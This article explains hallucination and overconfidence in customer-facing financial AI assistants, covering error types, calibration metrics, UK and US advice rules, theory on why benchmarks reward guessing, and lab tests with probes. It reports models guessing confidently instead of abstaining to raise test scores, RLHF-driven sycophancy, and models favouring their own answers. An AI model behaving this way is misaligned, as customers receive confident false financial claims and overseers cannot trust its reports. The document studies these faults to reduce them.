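# Hallucination and Overconfidence in Customer-Facing Financial AI Assistants, and Training Models to Express Uncertainty

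## Financial AI assistants, and what counts as a hallucinated or overconfident answer

Financial AI assistants are programs that answer questions about money in ordinary language, such as what a fee is for, how much tax is due on a pension withdrawal, or whether to pay off a loan early. Many now run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word and compose a new answer to each question. These models sometimes produce false statements, known as hallucinations, often in the same confident wording as true ones. A customer who cannot check an answer therefore has little basis for deciding whether to rely on it. Developers have tried training models to state a level of confidence or decline a question, giving them documents to answer from, limiting the topics they may cover, and passing hard questions to staff. Evaluating these remedies requires defining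 what counts as a wrong answer and how to measure confidence, and reports on the subject are often imprecise about both.

### Three kinds of assistant

The first financial assistants were scripted chatbots, which look for keywords in the customer's message or lead the customer through a menu, then return one of a fixed set of replies written by staff. These were still the most common kind in 2022, when about 37% of the US population used a bank's chatbot, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A scripted chatbot can return the wrong reply or an outdated one, but it cannot make up a fee that isn't in its scripts.

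In a financial firm's generative assistant, a language model writes the reply. The firm chooses the model, writes its standing instructions and decides which documents and account data it can use. US banks began moving toward this design around 2022 and 2023. A bank can also combine the two designs by using a language model only to work out what the customer wants, then returning a scripted reply.

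General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were not built for finance, but people ask them about money. Walster and Waters report in *The Early Adopters* that the share of people in the US who said they had used one for financial advice rose from 3% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 16% of UK consumers were using AI for at least one personal finance task in April 2026, and 61% of those users had it suggest what they should do. The survey question behind the 16% covered any AI-enabled tool, so the figure probably includes some use of firms' own assistants and is not comparable with the US figures.

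### Five faults in an answer

Suppose a customer with £20,000 asks about a one-year savings account that pays a fixed 4.5% and allows no withdrawals until the year is up. An assistant can fail this customer in at least five ways.

| Fault | Example | Hallucination? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated fact or rule | The answer promises a £100 loyalty bonus that does not exist | Yes |
| Outdated rule | The answer gives last year's rate, 5%, as the current one | Yes |
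| Arithmetic error | The answer puts a year's interest at £90; it is £900 | Yes |
| Omitted condition | The answer gives the rate and leaves out the ban on withdrawals | Only if the omission makes a statement false |
| Correct general answer that does not fit the customer | The answer describes the account accurately to someone who needs the money in three months for a tax bill | No |

The right-hand column counts a model's statement as a hallucination if it is false or if the documents the model was given do not support it. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, use a similar definition in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, a model gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25% when the latest data show 5.00%, and a check against those data flags the outdated figure as a hallucination. By contrast, NerdWallet,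 a personal finance website, lists an outdated source, a hallucination and missing information about the customer's situation as three separate reasons for a chatbot's inaccuracy.

The two parts of the definition can conflict when a rule is outdated. If a bank's help page still shows last year's rate and the assistant repeats it, the document supports the answer, but the answer is false. A test that compares answers with the supplied documents will mark it right, while one that uses the actual rate will mark it wrong. The reverse happens when a model adds a true fact that isn't in its documents. Two studies of the same assistant can therefore report quite different hallucination rates even if both are done correctly.

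Arithmetic errors count as hallucinations because the resulting figure is false, but they are worth recording separately because the fix is usually a calculator rather than better documents. Answers that omit conditions require judgement. "The account pays 4.5%" is true but incomplete, while "You can take your £900 whenever you like" is false. Many answers fall between these two, with every sentence accurate but the customer still misled, and a checker who goes sentence by sentence will miss such answers.

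Surveys of users cannot separate these faults. NerdWallet found that 9% of Americans who had asked a chatbot about personal finance reported receiving inaccurate information. That counts only the errors people noticed, and people are least likely to notice an invented rule on a subject they know nothing about. It is also of little use for identifying causes, since few respondents could tell an invented figure from an outdated one.

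An answer's accuracy is separate from how sure it sounds. If the 5% figure is false, "I think the rate is about 5%, but check the bank's page" and "The rate is 5%" are both wrong, but only the first warns the customer. The second is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer with no sign of doubt in either its wording or the model's measurable confidence. Those two signs can differ, so it matters how confidence is measured.

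### Three ways to measure confidence

The first measure is token probability. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Pesaranghader and Li give the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", with probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold". One can summarise the spread as entropy,

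$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which comes to about 0.90 here and would fall to about 0.4 if one word had a probability of 0.9 and the other two shared the rest. Low entropy means that the model strongly favours one continuation. The trouble is that the probabilities attach to words, and words are only loosely tied to facts. A model that splits its probability between "raise" and "increase" looks unsure while both words make the same claim. There is a practical obstacle too. A bank that rents a model through an outside company's interface may not get the full set of probabilities.

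Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids both problems, but the model has to answer each question several times. The tester allows some randomness in the choice of words, groups the answers by meaning and calculates each group's share. If four out of five answers state that a bank's profit rose and one states that it fell, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the same entropy formula gives about 0.50. If all five agree, it gives zero. A long reply also needs a separate check for each fact, because one overall score cannot show which claims are uncertain.

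Verbalized confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, as a number ("90%") or in words ("I am fairly sure"). A developer can train the model to include it, or ask for it in a follow-up question. Pesaranghader and Li cite evidence that models can often predict better than chance whether their answers are correct. Verbalized confidence is the only one of the three that a customer would normally see. The other two stay inside the system unless the firm builds something that acts on them, for instance by sending low-scoring answers to staff.

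A model that has thoroughly learned a wrong rule can give it high token probability, repeat it in every sample and write "95%" beside it, so none of these three signals measures truth. Pesaranghader and Li say that entropy measures "fail completely" on such high-confidence hallucinations, and use calibration to find them. Calibration helps, but less directly than they suggest, because it describes a batch of answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong. It can show that a model tends to be too sure of itself on tax questions, for example, but not whether the answer a particular customer receives is wrong.

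### Calibration and scoring

An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose it gives 100 answers and states 90% confidence in each. If 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, so a customer who trusted the stated confidence would expect 10 errors and get 30. Overconfidence can only be detected across many answers, because even a well-calibrated assistant would get a tenth of its answers at 90% confidence wrong.

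Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to answers with different confidence levels. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ the share of those answers that are right and $\text{conf}$ their average stated confidence. The 100 answers above fill one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. Because the ECE is an average, it can hide poor calibration in the bin that matters most to customers. Adding another 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right, lowers the ECE to 0.10, although the answers at 90% are as misleading as before.

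A second weakness of ECE is that it can be zero even when an assistant's stated confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, an assistant that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer has an ECE of zero.

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

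$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.6² = 0.36 at 60%. Lower confidence worsens the score when the answer is right, from 0.01 at 90% to 0.16 at 60%. For the 100 answers given at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, the average score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if the assistant had stated 50% every time. If it had stated 70%, it would have scored 0.21.

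No other single number would have done better than 70%, and that is a general property of the score. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the stated confidence is $p$, the expected cost is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. A score that gives the best expected result when one reports one's true probability is called a proper scoring rule. Such a rule is attractive as a training target because a model cannot improve its expected score by overstating its confidence or by hedging on every answer.

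AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 when confidence is no better than chance at separating them, as with the assistant that states 70% every time.

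### Information, guidance and regulated advice

An answer can be true and well calibrated even though the firm had no permission to give it. "This fund holds UK shares and charges 0.2% a year" is information. "People who will need their money within five years often keep it out of shares" is guidance, which helps someone narrow the options. "You retire in three years, so sell this fund" is a personal recommendation, which is regulated advice in the UK.

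According to the FCA's *Helping firms provide more support to customers making investment decisions*, a recommendation is personal if it concerns an investment and the firm either presents it as suitable for the customer or bases it on the customer's circumstances. Recommendations made only to the public are exempt, but this exemption probably does not cover chatbots, which reply to one person at a time. An authorised firm that stops short of a personal recommendation must still be clear, fair and not misleading, but it does not have to follow the detailed rules on suitability. Anyone who gives investment advice without authorisation generally commits an offence.

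Since April 2026, targeted support has offered something in between. Freeths' *Targeted support and the advice gap* describes it as a new regulated category. It allows an authorised firm to make a recommendation on pensions or investments to a group of customers with shared characteristics, and the law firm A&O Shearman notes that it has its own suitability duty.

General chatbots fit badly into this scheme. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA holds that they fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study for the FCA's board, notes that general chatbots may already produce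 recommendations more personal than targeted support allows. The study does not go as far as Fatchett, but recommends that the FCA review the boundary within three to six months. One open legal question is what it means for a general-purpose tool to advise "by way of business", which is part of the test for needing authorisation.

US law relies more on the adviser's duties. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people and firms paid to advise on securities, and it carries a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act in the client's best interest. Morga (2026), in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, writes that certified financial planners are legally responsible for giving the most fitting advice and AI tools are not. This is true of the tool, but a registered adviser that delivers its advice through software still owes the fiduciary duty.

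To avoid giving a correct general answer that doesn't suit the customer, an assistant has to ask about the customer's circumstances. But in both countries, the more it bases its reply on those circumstances, the closer the reply comes to regulated advice. An assistant that gives only general information avoids this problem but leaves the customer to judge whether the information applies to them. The FCA suggests that a firm can tell customers, where it is true, that it has not asked enough to know whether an investment suits them. A confidence score would not provide that warning, since a model can assign 99% confidence to a correct statement of a fund's charges without any information about when the customer needs the money.

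## Theory: why language models guess and sound certain

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then adjusts the base model to follow instructions and give answers people find useful. Both stages contribute to confident errors, and the most influential explanation of how comes from two linked papers.

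*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that pretraining alone leads to false statements about some facts, even if the training text contains no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalised the result and added that post-training does not remove the problem because the usual tests reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version of the 2025 paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

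### Writing true statements and recognising them

Recognising a true statement about a loan looks easier than writing one, because a writer has to avoid every false statement they could have made instead. Kalai and colleagues express this intuition as an inequality. A language model assigns a probability to every statement it could produce, so we can use it as a checker that labels a statement valid when its probability is high enough. The inequality shows that if this checker makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors.

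To make this exact, take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and errors, $\mathcal{E}$. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains only valid statements. The checker's test draws half its items from $p$ and half at random from the errors, and the checker labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Write $\text{err}$ for the share of the model's output that is false and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of test items that the checker mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

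$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The proof covers the checker's two possible mistakes. The first occurs when a false statement's probability is above the threshold. The test draws that statement with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the checker's. The second occurs when a true statement's probability falls below the threshold. If $\delta$ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. True statements there can receive only a little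 of it, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest must go to false statements.

If the checker mislabels 10% of items, false statements outnumber true ones 99 to 1, and $\delta$ is 0.01, then at least 18% of what the model generates is false. The bound is useful only when false statements greatly outnumber true ones. With one true and one false statement, as in a yes-or-no question, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ equals 1 and the inequality is uninformative. A separate theorem covers multiple choice.

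It also needs $\delta$ to be small, and pretraining tends to make it small. The training loss is the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training text, where $\hat{p}$ is the model's probability. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling their probabilities down or up would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the slope of the loss under that scaling, so it should be near zero once the model has stopped improving.

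### Facts that appear only once in training

The checker does well where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling or compound interest. A small lender's fee for a returned payment follows no such pattern, because no one can work it out from the lender's name or location. If the fee is absent from the training text, a model can only guess.

Nobody can directly count the facts missing from a sample, but a method due to Alan Turing estimates their share from the facts that are present. If a large share of the facts in the sample appear exactly once, a large share of further facts would be new.

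Suppose a training text contains a million statements of lenders' fees, each in whole dollars from $1 to $100. A big bank's fee appears on hundreds of comparison sites, but 300,000 of the statements give a fee that appears nowhere else in the text, such as a credit union's charge in its own leaflet. The once-seen share is therefore 30%, and by Turing's estimate, about 30% of further fee statements would concern fees that the text does not contain. A base model that imitates the text will put about 30% of its probability on fees it has never seen. For these, it picks among 100 equally plausible amounts and is right one time in 100, so roughly 29.7% of all the fee statements it generates are wrong.

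The 300,000 fees that the model saw once are used here only to estimate its errors on fees it never saw. It may have learned all 300,000.

The formal version subtracts some allowances. Let $s$ be the once-seen share among $N$ training examples, and let $m$ be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

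For the invented lenders, the minimum error rate is 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.12, or 16%, if $\delta$ is zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate only slightly above the once-seen share, which in this example means at most about 31%. The last term in the lower bound shrinks slowly as the number of fee statements grows. With 10,000 statements instead of a million, it is 0.90, and the bound falls below zero. For a narrow category, such as the exit fees of one country's mortgage lenders, the theorem gives a reason to expect errors but no usable estimate of their rate.

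The result also assumes that users' questions cover topics in the same proportions as the training text. Customers of a small credit union ask mostly about that credit union, so the model's error rate on their questions could be far above 30%.

The bound still holds when the training text includes many examples of "I don't know", because the theorem already allows for them. A base model learns how often such answers appear in the text, which has little to do with which facts the model itself is missing.

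Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining to produce errors about facts that appear often in the training data, or about facts that follow rules, such as sums. Yet models have often invented references to books and articles, even though most real publications appear in many places, so a low share of facts seen only once does not guarantee accuracy. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of these invented references.

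Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. Kalai and colleagues describe the results as largely supporting the theory, but the size of the effect varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data. A bank could use the theory to predict which of its products an assistant is most likely to get wrong, but not how often the assistant will get them wrong.

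### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline when it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, which is more than a blank earns, however small $p$ is. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined score this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give "I don't know" partial credit, but its grading scale may rank that reply below a passable answer with factual errors.

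The remedy they propose is to subtract points for errors. Let a wrong answer cost $L$ points. Answering is worth more than abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make a model answer only when its chance of being right exceeds some threshold $t$, set $L/(1+L) = t$, which gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

At $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should abstain. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 preprint), so the same model's expected score is 0.2 and it should answer.

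If a right answer about a fee is worth £10 to a customer and a wrong one costs £90, then $L$ is 9 and the assistant's confidence threshold for answering should be 90%. Real costs vary with the question and the customer, so Kalai and colleagues settle for stating a penalty in each test question, even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns below show scores in points per 100 questions, calculated by applying the penalty rule to the published percentages.

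| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −212 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −651 |

Accuracy is two percentage points higher for o4-mini than for gpt-5-thinking-mini, but o4-mini makes almost three times as many errors. Of the questions it answers, o4-mini gets 24% right, against 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of 1 for each error, even the more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini scores below zero, so it would have scored higher by leaving every question blank.

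For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison and added a condition in which they told the model to make its best guess. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. This is good evidence that the two models have similar knowledge and differ mainly in how often they guess.

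They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated a penalty and the scoring applied it, the safeguard raised every model's score.

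In the same experiment, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalties were 3 and 9 and there was no safeguard. They mostly abstained more as the penalty rose, but nowhere near enough. A bank that writes "answer only if you are certain" into an assistant's standing instructions should expect it to guess somewhat less, but still often.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and models by their scores, so whatever raises scores tends to persist. This is plausible, but none of this proves that leaderboards caused the guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating the two empirically.

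### What post-training does to calibration

Scoring explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it does not fully explain why the answer sounds certain or why the model's internal probabilities become less reliable after post-training.

The pretraining loss is a proper scoring rule, so misplaced confidence raises it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use this to explain why base models are often calibrated at the level of meaning as well as individual words. If a model were 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its most likely answer. Pretraining should make this easy correction, provided the model can predict its likely answer before generating it. Post-training often replaces this loss with a reward for preferred or correct answers, which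 removes the incentive for calibration.

They ran more than 650 experiments, sampling 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all the base models, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were overconfident. The most informative comparison was between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. The version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was not. This suggests that the training objective, rather than the switch to a chat assistant, caused the poor calibration, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

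*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the change in six open models answering multiple-choice questions. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error by 0.131. Putting the question in chat format added another 0.027 to the error. The overall increase in error varied widely between models, with Llama 3.1 70B going from 0.057 to 0.109 and Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.421.

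They also found that models favour answers presented as their own. The model's confidence in an answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, when the prompt presented the answer as the model's earlier reply rather than the user's. A firm that has a model grade its own replies could reduce this bias by presenting each reply as the user's.

Base models with well-calibrated token probabilities still write down poorly calibrated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models for a percentage on each answer option, including the wrong ones. The calibration error was already high in the base models, averaging 0.39, and post-training made it worse, with an average of 0.61 in chat format.

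Human preferences add to the problem through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Training cannot discourage errors that raters miss, and *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that raters were less likely to find errors in assertive answers.

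The bias seems to be mainly against hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters marked down words of doubt and slightly preferred plain statements to ones with added words of certainty. This fits the way confident errors usually read, as plain statements such as "The rate is 5%" with no words of certainty or doubt. For numerical confidence, however, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models consistently preferred the same answer with a higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

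Models can still become overconfident when reinforcement learning uses a program instead of human raters to check answers, such as maths results. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models' confidence rose and their overconfidence worsened during this kind of training.

### The same causes in financial questions

The once-seen bound applies most closely to rare product terms. The theory predicts more errors about a small lender's charges than about a large bank's. It also suggests these errors should be relatively easy to catch, because a model guessing among many amounts will often give a different one each time it is asked. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for a birthday three times and got three different wrong dates.

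Yearly changes in tax limits cause a different and probably worse problem. Suppose an allowance stood at $6,000 for five years and rose to $7,000 after most of the training text was written. The old figure would appear thousands of times in that text. The once-seen bound does not account for this error because it assumes that facts do not change. Repeated sampling is also unlikely to expose it, because the model has learned its text correctly and will tend to repeat the old figure.

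A model that loses track of which country a question concerns can confuse similar national rules. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this kind of error with an old type of model that saw only the previous two words. It could not distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", so it had to get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. Modern models read the whole question, but a customer who asks about "the tax-free savings limit" may not name a country. The best reply is to ask which country they mean, but a test that scores answers only as right or wrong gives no credit for asking.

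Multi-step sums have no statistical floor on errors, since arithmetic follows rules. The errors come from a model that is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems in steps, spelled the word out and got it right. Errors can still build up across steps, since five steps that are each 98% reliable give a correct result only 90% of the time. Step-by-step working also worsened calibration in the maths tests by Nakkiran and colleagues. Base models became underconfident, and post-trained models were overconfident on the harder problems. Working in steps may therefore make a model's confidence scores less useful even when it makes the answers more accurate.

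A false premise leaves the model with a sentence that has no true continuation. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins to list the names of "The 15 Elves of San Salami". The same thing happens when a customer asks how to claim a loan's "first-year fee refund" and no such refund exists. Auditors have tested public chatbots with a false-premise question about UK individual savings accounts. The model should correct the premise, but writers seldom stop partway through a text to correct themselves. Post-training may not help much. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF can increase sycophancy, in which a model shifts its confidence to agree with the user's beliefs.

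### How far the argument holds

The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is easy to misread because "calibrated" has a different meaning there than it does for stated confidence. Kalai and Vempala's condition compares how often a model generates each statement with how often such statements occur in real text. An assistant that withholds every doubtful answer violates that condition, yet its stated confidence could still match its accuracy perfectly. The theorem therefore does not rule out training a model to write "70%" on answers that are right 70% of the time.

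Studies differ on whether base models are calibrated. The results from Nakkiran and colleagues support the assumption that they are, at least for direct answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports calibration errors above 0.3, mostly from overconfidence, in every base model it tested on maths. The two studies may have measured confidence differently or defined "base model" differently. A developer should check the assumption for the model they are using.

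Giving up calibration does little to prevent hallucination. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training text. They prove that a model with any innovation will hallucinate with high probability, calibrated or not, and that more training text alone does not prevent this. The proof assumes that true statements are rare among possible ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. These assumptions fit a lender's fee reasonably well, but not a monthly repayment that has never been printed, because anyone with the formula can calculate it.

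A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can answer only the listed questions and sums. Retrieval grounding instead puts the relevant facts in the prompt. Once the fee schedule is there, the fee is no longer an unseen fact. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a document it has been given, since one can check the reply against the document. But when the search finds nothing useful, training under right-or-wrong scoring still favors guessing over saying "I don't know".

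*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive argument altogether, contending that a language model must always produce a next token and cannot withhold an answer, so rewards can change only the style of its output. This doesn't seem to rule out abstention, because "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no answer to half of the SimpleQA questions. But the argument is a fair warning that a model abstains by producing words it has learned when to use, and it can produce them at the wrong time.

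According to another group of proofs, from computability theory, any model must fail on some inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that such failures can nevertheless be made as rare as one likes with enough good data and a suitable algorithm. The mathematics is sound, but it does not guarantee that anybody can collect the data, which is harder for a lender that changes its fees every quarter.

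The most practical objection, reported in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, is about money. Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argues that users would soon abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance even 30% of the time, and that estimating confidence would add to computing costs. Xing's point about users is a prediction, and it fits a general chatbot better than a bank's assistant. A chatbot company may lose subscribers when its model declines questions, but a bank may have to refund a fee that its assistant misstates, so the bank has reason to set a higher $t$.

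## Laboratory tests on financial documents: error rates and whether confidence gives warning

The easiest way to test whether a model is less confident when it is wrong is to ask it thousands of questions that a program can mark. Most researchers therefore give each model the same part of a company's annual report and ask for a figure that it can find in the text or calculate from it. The program then compares the model's response with a reference answer. The drawback is that these questions, about figures such as a corporation's operating margin, differ from those of a bank's customers, who ask about their own overdrafts.

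Much of this work uses two public datasets. FinQA contains questions that financial analysts wrote about large US companies' filings from 1999 to 2019. Most of the questions need several steps of calculation. TAT-QA has shorter questions about tables in annual reports, and a model can copy more of the answers from the page.

Even these tests are not marked perfectly. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) lists wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and unsolvable problems in public test sets, some of which are derived from FinQA and TAT-QA. Such faults inflate counts of confident errors in particular, because a model that consistently gives the right answer is marked wrong every time if the reference answer is wrong.

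### Wrong answers that a model keeps repeating

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each model answered each question once, as it would for a user, and then eight more times with some randomness. Wang called the first answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. The marking program accepted any figure within 2% of the reference answer and ignored most differences of scale, such as a percentage written as a decimal.

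The table shows the results for about 6,100 FinQA questions, as shares of all answers.

| Model | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% |

Qwen3-8B was confident and wrong in 19% of all its answers, and confident and correct in 64%. About 23% of its confident answers were therefore wrong (19 / (64 + 19)), compared with just under 20% for Gemma and about 15% for Llama.

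The table also shows how many errors a firm could catch by asking again and looking for disagreement. Only 11 of every 30 errors fell among the unsure answers for Qwen3-8B, compared with 35 of every 40 for Llama. Llama was the least accurate of the three models, but its errors were the easiest to catch this way.

Marking errors explain only a small part of this. A second language model re-marked 60 answers that the program had marked wrong, and its marks differed on four. Wang estimates that 4% to 6% of all marks are mistaken, split about equally between right answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked right. Even if Qwen was confident in every right answer marked wrong, correcting those marks would lower its 19% by only two or three percentage points. On TAT-QA, confident errors made up 4% to 7% of answers.

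### Looking for warning signs in confident answers

Wang also tested whether other signals could identify the errors among the confident answers. Some came from token probabilities. Another, called P(True), shows the model its own answer in a new prompt and compares the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False". The best single signal had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.63, depending on the model and dataset, where 0.5 is chance. These scores are low partly because of how the confident answers were selected, since a model gives high probability to an answer it repeats every time.

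Asking a model whether it is confident gives only limited warning of errors. In *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025), 25% to 30% of the answers that models labeled confident were wrong, compared with 46% to 62% of the rest. But the weaker of the two models labeled 78% of its answers confident and the stronger 89%, so about 63% of the weaker model's errors and 81% of the stronger model's carried that label. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found a similar pattern on general tables outside finance, where models' stated confidence averaged 89% to 99% but only 66% to 76% of their answers were right.

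Wang's alternative was to look inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces several thousand numbers for every token, known as activations. Wang took them from a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged them over the tokens of the answer, and trained a simple classifier, a linear probe, to predict whether the answer was right:

$$m(x) = \sigma(w^\top \bar{h}(x) + b)$$

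Here $\bar{h}(x)$ is the averaged list of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant that the probe learns from answers already marked right or wrong. The function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. Wang tested the probe only on documents that were not in its training data.

Among confident answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.68 to 0.77. On FinQA, it exceeded that of the best output signal by 0.13 to 0.15 for all three models, well beyond sampling error. The evidence from TAT-QA is weaker because each model gave only 44 to 74 confident wrong answers, and for two of the three models the probe's true advantage could be zero.

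An AUROC of 0.70 is better compared with a rough baseline of 0.63 than with the chance level of 0.5. Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which had learned nothing, and it reached 0.625 by using surface features of the text. The baseline is rough because this control used a smaller pilot set and included unsure answers. A probe that read the activations before the model had written any of its answer scored 0.70 to 0.73 on confident FinQA answers, so much of what the probe detects may be the difficulty of the question rather than an error in the answer.

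The probe also transferred badly between datasets. Training it on one and testing it on the other lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the model's own output signals. A bank that trained a probe on mortgage questions could not assume it would work on card fees. The bank would also need to run the model itself, since companies that rent out models do not normally expose the models' activations.

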